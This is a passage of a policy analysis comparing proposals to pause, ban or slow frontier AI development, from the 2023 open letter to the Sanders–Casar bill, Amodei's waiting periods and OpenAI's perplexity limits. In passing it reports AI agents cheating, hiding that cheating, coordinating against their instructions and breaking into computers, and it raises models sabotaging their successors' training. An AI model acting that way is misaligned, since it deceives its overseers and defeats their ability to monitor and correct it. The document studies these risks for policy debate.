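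No leading company paused. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 at the time, but he did not present this as complying with the call for a pause. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. By June 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, had identified more than 30 models trained at GPT-4's scale, which it puts at over 10²⁵ operations. Governments did start on parts of the list without a pause, setting up safety institutes and writing rules that use compute thresholds.

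Critics and advocates draw opposite lessons from this. Critics say that dozens of models have passed the letter's GPT-4 limit without a catastrophe. That is evidence against GPT-4 as the place to stop, but weaker evidence against the letter's worry about a race nobody controls. Yudkowsky's prediction is about superhuman systems, so the years without a catastrophe since 2023 barely test it. This is a real weakness in his case, because only the disaster itself would test it properly. Advocates conclude that voluntary appeals fail because no company will stop alone, and remarks by company heads support them. Sanders's office notes that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and that Amodei made similar comments about other countries in February.

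### From six months to no end date

Yudkowsky respected the people who signed the letter but did not join them, because he thought a six-month pause was too little. He wrote that researchers had taken more than sixty years to bring AI to its 2023 level, and that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long.

He proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. In the article's most notorious sentence, he added that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. This follows from his premise that a single forbidden run could kill everyone, since tolerating the run would then be more dangerous than risking a military clash. For anyone less sure of that premise, the risk of starting a war over a data centre is a strong reason to reject the remedy.

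In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft treaty based on this position. It aims to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence through measures that include inspections and limits on training compute. The treaty has no fixed end date and is meant to last until AI development can go ahead without catastrophic risk.

PauseAI, a campaign group founded by Joep Meindertsma in 2023, holds street protests calling for an international halt to training the most powerful general systems until developers know how to build them safely and the public can keep them under democratic control. Some of its supporters describe the goal more concretely as a halt at today's level of capability.

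The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a narrower halt than the 2023 letter, but one that could last longer. *Superintelligence ban*, an encyclopedia entry, lists Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Richard Branson and Steve Wozniak among the signatories. The letter would have stopped work already under way, whereas the statement leaves current training alone. A company could support the statement and still start a larger training run, provided it didn't expect the run to produce superintelligence. The letter's pause could have ended after six months, but the statement's prohibition would last until there is both scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in".

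The second condition is more unusual because it would let the public refuse even if scientists agreed that the safety problem was solved. People might not want machines to take over most of their work, for example. The prohibition is therefore partly a claim about who is entitled to decide, and technical progress alone could not lift it.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The draft of Sanders's March 2026 bill to stop construction of new AI data centres quotes the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement in support (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). His September bill with Casar targets the models themselves.

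Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban artificial superintelligence on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September, though MeriTalk gives 3 September as the date of introduction. The press release from 3 September, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the bill "forthcoming", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet out. The sponsors' later release, reposted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, says they introduced the bill "today". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) places the unveiling on Wednesday 23 September and mentions the announcement earlier in the month.

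The definition of superintelligence changed between those dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's first summary, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill text is narrower, requiring a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, which in the sponsors' release includes overthrowing the federal government. The ban on building or deploying such a system is permanent.

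The pause would apply to advanced AI, which the sponsors define as systems trained using 10²⁵ or more operations. It would begin immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call, companies would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public.

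The cabinet-level department would take advice from a board of AI experts and monitor frontier systems at every stage, including research models that a company never means to release, like the one behind most of the July breach. Officials could order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or make it inoperable, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. They would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, although the advocates' own account suggests that it might be too late by then.

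A company that broke the law could be dissolved and lose its intellectual property and other assets. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Tom's Guide, the prison terms apply to reckless violations by company decision-makers and by people outside companies.

The bill would commit the United States to seeking agreements against superintelligence worldwide, coordinating with allies and using tools such as export controls. The domestic pause would not depend on any of this. When people in the technology industry objected to a mandatory pause without an international agreement, Casar answered that letting companies set limits by their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't address what a foreign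 rival would do in the meantime. Sanders came closer when he pointed to Reagan's nuclear treaty with Gorbachev in an interview with the Associated Press (AP report published in the Los Angeles Times as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people "shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares many of the sponsors' fears, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". The bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it, and it has little chance of passing in a Republican Congress. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three competing frontier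 AI bills by early December. Each would let a regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models.

A British bill with a similar aim is no closer to becoming law. The nonprofit ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it, but private members' bills very rarely pass, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

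### Can a law define superintelligence, and do existing models already qualify?

The summaries of the Sanders–Casar bill compare AI with "human cognitive performance" without specifying whose. If the standard is an average adult, the best models of late 2026 may already exceed it on many tasks, including programming, translation and most written exams. If it is the leading expert in each field, probably no existing model qualifies. The October 2025 statement avoided this ambiguity by setting a much higher bar, describing superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

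The word "most" is just as ambiguous. Existing models outperform people in most cognitive work if it is divided into exam subjects, but the answer changes if it is divided into jobs that take weeks, require remembering last month's decisions and involve using ordinary software by sight. The first summary's phrases "match or exceed" and "a broad range" came close to describing models already on sale. The sponsors may have tightened the wording for that reason, although they haven't said so.

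A third part of the bill probably does describe existing models. Casar highlighted its ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Axios reports that in July OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination, which seems to require some capacity to deceive humans, and admitted to one another that they were breaking their instructions. The sponsors' own release says that AI models have created new viruses and automated research to build smarter AI. If those claims are right, the bill might outlaw several current products. But the release also says the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that models would be repaired rather than banned. The bill's whole effect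 on existing models could depend on which interpretation is adopted.

Vagueness is a bigger problem when the penalty is prison. American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids. Recklessness normally means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, and the advocates themselves argue that nobody can tell in advance which training run will cross the line. If they are right, every large run risks being a crime, and a cautious lawyer would advise against all of them. If advocates want that result, Congress would do better to forbid large runs openly.

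The bill's pause applies at a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which an engineer can check before a training run and the department could adjust later. The threshold is broad, since Epoch AI had counted at least 30 models above it by mid-2025, but Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he is hopeful about the technology's potential for medical breakthroughs. The precursor list has a similar purpose, because officials can test whether a system helps design a weapon more easily than they can test for superintelligence. Casar also told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Advocates can fairly reply that legislators often begin with a general prohibition and leave an agency to write the detailed rules. That approach works best for civil rules the agency can revise, and is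 less suitable when the penalty is 20 years in prison.

The definition matters least to PauseAI supporters who only want models to get no stronger than they are today. They don't have to describe a machine that nobody has built, though they still need a way to measure present capability, which is difficult.

### What would count as safe enough to resume?

The proposals differ most in how they end.

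| Proposal | What it stops | What ends it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training beyond GPT-4 | Six months or more | Companies, or governments if they step in |
| MIRI draft treaty | Progress towards superintelligence | Ability to proceed without catastrophic risk | Governments that join |
| October 2025 statement | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Nobody named |
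| Sanders–Casar pause | Development of systems at or above 10²⁵ operations | A staffed department with rules | US government |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Superintelligence | Nothing scheduled | Congress, by repealing it |

A halt "until proven safe" need not last forever. Opponents often say it would, because nobody can prove that a complex machine will never do harm, and they are right if "proven" is taken literally. But regulators approve medicines and aircraft without such proof, once they have enough evidence about a defined use. The October 2025 statement would require only broad consensus.

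The objection has a harder version. Drug regulators get their evidence by giving the drug to volunteers in stages. If step 4 of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is correct, no trial of a superintelligence is safe to run, and trials of weaker systems don't settle whether it is safe. Scientists would then have to reach consensus from theory, from better ways of reading a model's weights, and from experiments on systems that differ from a superintelligence in the respect that matters. They might manage it, since engineers sometimes understand a system well enough to trust a first attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares think people would need to become considerably smarter first, and they favour research on enhancing human intelligence. An advocate who accepts a weaker version of step 4 can be more hopeful about reaching consensus, but gives up part of the reason for stopping now.

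Even a lot of evidence might not produce consensus, because some researchers already believe that superintelligence would be controllable and others may never believe it. "Broad" consensus therefore needs a numerical threshold and someone to measure agreement. Public buy-in could mean a poll, an act of Congress or a referendum in every country affected. If nobody is named to judge whether these conditions have been met, the prohibition stays for as long as anyone influential disputes that they have.

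The Sanders–Casar pause has the opposite fault. Its end condition is easy to check, but a department can hire its staff and publish its rules without anyone having learned how to control a superhuman system. The president would also heavily influence the timing. Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". A president with that view could appoint officials to write weak rules and end the pause in months. Refusing to fill the posts would prolong the pause, which he presumably wouldn't want, so sham rules are the more likely failure.

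Advocates say that if their condition can never be met, as critics charge, then nobody should build superintelligence. If a company can't show that its reactor is safe, regulators don't lower the standard so that it can open. Sanders told reporters that he would rather be called an alarmist than be "asleep at the wheel" as a father or grandfather, Common Dreams reports. The argument is strongest for people who think that existing AI, or narrow systems built for medicine and science, can deliver most of the benefits. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure diseases that nothing else will cure has to weigh the patients who would die during a ban that might last for decades.

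## The case for a graduated slowdown

A slowdown would delay cures for those patients much less than a ban would. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and the wait is personal for him because his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He still asked the industry to slow down. He wrote in September that progress would "still seem fast" and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong.

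People who might have lived would die in that year or two, so the delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk. Amodei thinks it would because current models are worth studying. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares slowing down to study their alignment with studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 cheat, hide what they are doing and break into computers, which is alarming but gives researchers real misbehaviour to study.

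This is also a reason not to stop altogether. After a halt, researchers could study only the models they already had, while a slowdown would keep supplying new ones. But each new model is potentially more dangerous, so the argument holds only if there is a period when models are capable enough to be informative but still too weak to cause a catastrophe. Amodei evidently believes the industry is in such a period. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that its lessons won't carry over to a system strong enough to defeat people. Someone unsure who is right still has a reason to make the period last longer.

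A slowdown also requires less of companies than a pause. A company that would never agree to stop might accept a rule that delays each of its models by a few weeks, as long as its rivals accept it too. No leading company paused in response to the 2023 letter. Three of Amodei's rivals publicly backed his September essay, though their support didn't commit them to anything.

### From an option to a request

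In its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said only that it wanted the world to have the option of slowing down. The employees' petition of 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, was similarly careful. Its 1,386 signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They argued that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down together.

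Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Personal comments from some signatories show how much they left open. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thought that such measures would work only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

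By September, Amodei wanted to slow AI development as well as build the means to slow it. He gave two reasons. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face breach, and he urged every frontier company to act as if it had happened to them.

He proposed three steps. First, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take the first step alone and did so at once. The second would need government support, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

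On 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation on his site. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes in detail the outline's five principles, which would bind only frontier companies: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and capability thresholds.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. Usually a company gives testers a nearly finished model and a short time to examine it. Under Amodei's plan, a team from a group such as METR would stay at the company, check whether it was keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both the training process and the resulting models. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any commitment about pace. For example, an embedded evaluator could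 look through internal systems to check a company's claim that it had kept a new model out of its own research, which people without that access would have little chance of checking.

An evaluator responsible for reporting incidents might have raised the alarm during the eight weeks when OpenAI failed to understand what its agents were doing, or might have misread the signs, as OpenAI's managers did.

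Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. American examiners spend years on a single large bank, reading its internal reports and questioning its managers. Their record is mixed. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Those supervisors had legal authority, whereas METR's staff were at Anthropic as guests.

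Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, called the promise of embedded evaluators an excellent commitment but thinks that it "has not entirely survived contact with reality". He says companies let evaluators in but don't give them employee-like access, because they have intellectual property to protect and full access is expensive and annoying to provide. Readers can't easily judge how far the access falls short, since Anthropic removed much of METR's evidence from the published assessment. Amodei would in effect require every frontier company to provide the access. That would help only if the law specified which systems and records evaluators could see, because "employee-like" could describe the access of a senior researcher or a new recruit.

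### Testing, thresholds and the power to block

Under the November outline, a company would have to assess its alignment work, monitoring and security each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would then test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. If they found an unacceptable risk, regulators could block the model's release, internal use or training.

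This goes well beyond what Anthropic wanted in June. The framework it proposed then, alongside an essay by Amodei, had developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, so each company would choose its own evaluator. Blocking training is harder than blocking a release because there is no model to test when training starts. A regulator would have to judge the company's precautions and guess the new model's abilities from earlier or smaller models.

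Capability thresholds would govern the overall pace. A qualified agency would set levels of ability in advance, and if a model passed one before the company's safety measures had improved to match, the agency could stop the model's training or deployment. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, and there is good reason to agree with him, because the computation needed for a given level of performance has fallen. But as Diario TI notes, he gives no values for the thresholds. A low threshold could stop development within months and a high one might never affect anybody, so readers who like the principle may be agreeing to very different policies.

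Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think any scheme of this kind will fail. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), they argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine what dangers a model might pose, so they can't approve models case by case. Companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

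A graduated slowdown depends on testers being able to tell how dangerous a model is, and they seem able to do this for some dangers but not others. They can tell fairly reliably whether a model helps with a known kind of cyberattack, but not yet whether it has learned to hide its faults. A regulator could avoid wrongly approving a model by holding back any it can't test properly. For loss of control, though, that might mean a long pause, which Amodei opposes.

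Mowshowitz doesn't see how to specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't game. He says Anthropic itself wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept another as its real policy. He supports the reports and wants auditors to check them, but he also wants Anthropic to explain what would give the audits force.

### What a waiting period does to the schedule

The waiting period is the most original part of the plan and the easiest to quantify. Amodei distinguishes between AI that assists human researchers and full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. He says models can't do this yet but could "in the near future". He wants to prevent a new model from immediately starting work on the next one.

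Anthropic's own 14-day wait covers only research meant to advance upcoming models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, and staff can keep using older models for that research. The legal version would initially last 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it. It would apply to a much more capable model and exempt safety work.

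Anthropic waits only 14 days, although Amodei, its chief executive, recommends at least 60. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he said the company may lengthen the wait and that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting on its successor immediately. A company that waits alone also bears the whole competitive disadvantage, which may also explain the shorter wait. Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary measures, including a six-week delay to its next training run, as experiments and not permanent commitments.

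Suppose a company produces a new model every 120 days. If it had to wait 14 days in each cycle and did no work on the next model during that time, the cycle would lengthen to 134 days, an increase of 12%. A 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 50%, and a 90-day wait by 75%.

The real delay would be shorter than the wait because research wouldn't stop. People would keep working, older models would keep helping them, and the company might already have started pretraining the next model. The company would lose only the extra speed the new model would have added. If research during the wait runs at a fraction *r* of the speed it would reach with the new model, the delay is the length of the wait multiplied by (1 − *r*).

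| Wait | No research during the wait | Research at half speed | Research at 80% speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12% longer | 6% longer | 2% longer |
| 60 days | 50% longer | 25% longer | 10% longer |
| 90 days | 75% longer | 38% longer | 15% longer |

The last column shows the case where the new model would speed up research by a quarter. In that case, Anthropic's 14-day wait sets its research back by less than three days per model. Even the longest wait in Amodei's proposed range sets it back by 18 days.

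These percentages don't show that the wait slows a company more as self-improvement gets stronger, because the more a new model would accelerate research, the more the company loses by not using it. The wait also limits how often a model can help build its successor. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 rounds a year, a 60-day wait 6, and a 90-day wait 4.

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, told TechCrunch that the proposed waits are "too fast". He said that the industry could still get dangerously close to full self-improvement and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". His concern about the waits is reasonable, because if each round doubled some ability, four rounds would multiply it by 16 in a year. He overlooks the capability thresholds, which could stop an acceleration if an agency set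 them low enough, but they don't do much to answer his objection until they have values.

Fourteen days is also little time to learn about a new model. METR usually needs a week or two just to measure a time horizon. Sixty or ninety days would allow slower work, such as following up odd behaviour or repeating a suspicious test.

A developer could also try to get around the law. If the wait covers only a "much more capable" model, the developer might train a series of slightly better ones, none of which triggers it. The exemption for safety work is another weak point, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is safety work but also makes the model better at research.

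### Stricter schedules from the AI Futures Project

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), published the week after the employees' petition, proposes four options for domestic regulation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had spent less than a week on the options and called them tentative, but they are more specific than Amodei's proposals, and most are much stricter.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their computing power to run finished models for outside customers. The researchers see the pause as a stopgap while officials prepare something better, so the slowdown they propose may begin with one.

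Their second option would let training resume under quotas. A company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research. That would leave no more than 5% for everything else, including all secret work on making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access would check the shares, and the government would measure capability and adjust the quotas. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, which would discourage them from using it to develop anything they wanted to keep from competitors. Auditors therefore wouldn't have to distinguish safety work from capability work.

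One proposed alternative to quotas is a waiting period of perhaps nine months before a company may use a model for AI research. If a new model came out every 120 days, researchers would usually be working with a model two generations behind the newest, and sometimes three. Besides slowing development, the wait is meant to delay the use of models capable enough to sabotage the training of their successors or shape those successors to serve their own aims.

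The last option is a ceiling on the risk from each company, as estimated by independent assessors. The researchers give the example of less than 1% existential risk per month. A 1% monthly risk adds up to about 11% over a year, which few people would accept from any other industry. The researchers consider this the ideal system if officials run it well, because a company with strong evidence of safety could go faster. But they concede that such judgments are subjective, which makes the system vulnerable to incompetent or malicious governments. In November, Westover and Sheffield, from the same organisation, also said that nobody knows how to make the kind of assessment this system depends on.

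Amodei's plan is mild compared with these options. But the stricter options lose some of its main advantage, since a company that would tolerate a 60-day wait might fight hard against a rule that left it 5% of its computing power for undisclosed research. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could impose such rules now with little preparation, and hope to extend them to other countries later.

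### OpenAI's limit on how far AI may exceed people

A few hours after Amodei's November essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They start from a different worry, that even a perfectly aligned system might slip out of human control if it became too intelligent for people to understand. They therefore want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold.

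In principle this is stricter than Amodei's plan, under which a system could become as capable as its developers liked if safety kept up. Altman admitted that it is "a high-level idea" in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces. He also said that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations to decide where the thresholds lie. A week earlier, its chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from training it to predict a very large body of data, so developers should track how well it predicts.

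Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, measures how well a model predicts text or code it hasn't seen before. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The tester takes the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averages these logarithms over the whole text and reverses the sign. A lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

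*OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) and *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (The Free Press Journal) report the figures below from Pachocki's post. The third column assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
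| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki expects more transformative abilities in the last range but doesn't know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. He wants developers to agree on a limit they won't cross until their ability to understand and monitor models reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Further limits would follow.

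Perplexity has advantages as a basis for pacing AI development. Developers already measure it, and because it falls smoothly as models improve, they can see a limit approaching. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considered it much better for this purpose than computing power, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

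Pachocki himself lists serious weaknesses in the measure. Developers use different training and test data, a score doesn't translate directly into ability at particular tasks, and nobody knows the lowest achievable value. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief made the same point about comparing companies, and that researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. Differences in test data are a serious problem because OpenAI's model, at 0.76, is only 0.06 from the range where Pachocki expects new abilities, and a different choice of test data could easily shift a score by more than that.

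The measure also doesn't capture much of what happens after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning makes models more capable without lowering their perplexity. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that results in mid-2023 first convinced him OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models, and he realised that he would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in his lifetime. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed this advance, which is presumably why he wants other measurements beside it.

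OpenAI's scores come from tests on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them. A neutral body could partly fix this by keeping one secret set of texts and having embedded evaluators run every company's models on it. The evaluators would need to adjust for differences in how companies split text into tokens, but that is a manageable technical job.

It is less clear who would enforce the limit. OpenAI relies on common standards among companies and gives governments no specific role, whereas Amodei wants the law to decide, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. The plans could be compatible, and Amodei has welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure. An agreement among companies could also start sooner than a law. But Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would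 happen to a company that crossed it. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, but its plan includes no way to check.

### Whether the companies mean it

Sanders rejects a gradual slowdown. When you are racing towards a cliff, he said, "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal". The comparison is fair if the danger is close and people know it. Supporters of a slowdown think that how close it is remains uncertain and that they can learn more as development continues, but that uncertainty may also be a reason to stop.

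Other critics care less about the plan than about who is proposing it. In September, Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asked whether the industry should police itself at all. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei partly answers this objection in his November essay, where he calls for binding law and warns against trusting large technology companies to regulate themselves. The objection applies more fully to OpenAI's plan.

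Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the research group LawAI, liked many of the November essay's proposals but doesn't believe that Anthropic will act on them. He says the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. It would have overridden certain state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. In November Amodei instead wanted a federal law that sets a minimum, leaves states free to go further and doesn't shield companies from liability. Bullock thinks Anthropic now treats the October draft as a mistake, and he doesn't find that explanation plausible. He concludes that the company wants to race towards self-improving AI with as little democratic oversight as possible.

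The record doesn't fully support that conclusion. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that Anthropic also backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which it could have opposed. But a company can comply with a transparency law without ever slowing down, so Anthropic's support for these laws is little evidence of whether it would accept one that could stop it. Amodei has promised to make passing his five principles one of his top priorities as chief executive. Bullock replied by suggesting that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and ask Anthropic whether it supports it. Congress already has three bills that would let a regulator block dangerous models, so the company could begin by saying which it would accept.

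## The case for pausing only when a danger threshold is crossed

Until Congress passes one of those bills, the main rules on when an American developer must stop training are the ones it has written for itself. These are usually if-then commitments, which require the company to have specified safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain capability, or else stop training. For example, if a model could help a beginner make a known biological weapon, the company might need filters that block such requests and enough security to prevent theft of the model's weights.

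The case for a conditional pause starts with the time and goodwill that a halt uses up when it is called before anyone can point to a danger. If the industry had stopped at GPT-4 in 2023, companies would have given up products and revenue to guard against successors that turned out not to be catastrophic. Their leaders would then have found it harder to ask for a second halt in 2026, when models were breaking into computers. If companies instead promise to stop at a threshold, they give up little until a test shows a reason to stop.

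Suppose there is a one in five chance that the next model will cross a danger threshold that justifies a six-month pause. A company that pauses regardless loses six months, while one that pauses only if the model crosses the threshold loses an average of 1.2 months. But if tests miss a quarter of dangerous models, the second company has a 5% chance of continuing with one. That risk may be tolerable if the danger is stolen passwords, but not if it is a pandemic.

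A conditional promise is also easier to agree on. People who expect no danger can sign it without expecting to give anything up, and people who think danger is close get a commitment before much money is at stake. The promise also gives a company that wants to keep training a reason to build the safeguards early, which it wouldn't have if the halt ended on a fixed date.

### Promises that companies can revise

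Companies began publishing these commitments in 2023, well before anyone knew how to measure most of the dangers. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared them to a minimum viable product, the rough first version a software company releases to learn what is wrong with it. He conceded they were often vague and thinly justified.

Karnofsky defended these commitments anyway. Nuclear regulators can quantify the risk from a reactor because they study a limited set of failures that could damage its core. Nobody can do the same for AI and biological weapons until a model exists that could help build such a weapon, and by then the risk may already be serious. Karnofsky thought that mature risk management could take decades, and that delaying AI or leaving it unregulated for that long would be worse than having companies publish rough commitments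 and improve them quickly. He suggested that critics look less at rigour and more at how often companies revise their commitments and whether they resolve the open questions.

Tests and safeguards should change as people learn, but the same flexibility is less suitable for a promise to stop. That promise is valuable because it binds the company even when it would rather continue, and a company that can revise the promise at any time can remove it just when it applies.

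A developer that pledges to pause at a threshold can later drop the pledge, as Anthropic did. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into safety levels with stricter requirements at each step. Anthropic pledged to temporarily pause training more powerful models if its models' abilities grew faster than its capacity to meet those requirements. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and Semafor reported that the company had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing development.

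A reasonable argument for the change is that if several companies are about to train equally dangerous models, one of them stopping removes only part of the danger, and the company that stops may be the most careful. But the new condition removes the promise in a close race, when people most need it. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have a lead it would call significant.

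Amodei still makes a broader promise, writing in November that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He attaches no test or threshold to this promise, and nobody outside the company judges whether Anthropic should have changed its mind. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the sceptic thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would notice if safe development were impossible.

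### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, labeled "Beta," in December 2023. Under it, staff rated each model's dangers from low to critical, and the company could keep developing a model only if it rated "high" or below with safeguards in place.

OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High level needs strong safeguards before release. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It must also keep the risk sufficiently low during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

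Read literally, the word "specified" lets OpenAI end the halt once it has written down what adequate protection would be, although the separate rule on risk during development still applies. OpenAI also judges its own compliance. An internal group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity has become easier to reach. Under the 2023 version, a model reached it by being able to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets by itself. The 2025 version kept the second criterion but changed the first to flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems". This makes the commitment more cautious, since a model might never be able to exploit flaws in all software. Still, *OpenAI rewrote its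 Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the revision, called the new threshold "extremely high" and said it was unclear how much assurance OpenAI would demand from its safeguards against misuse.

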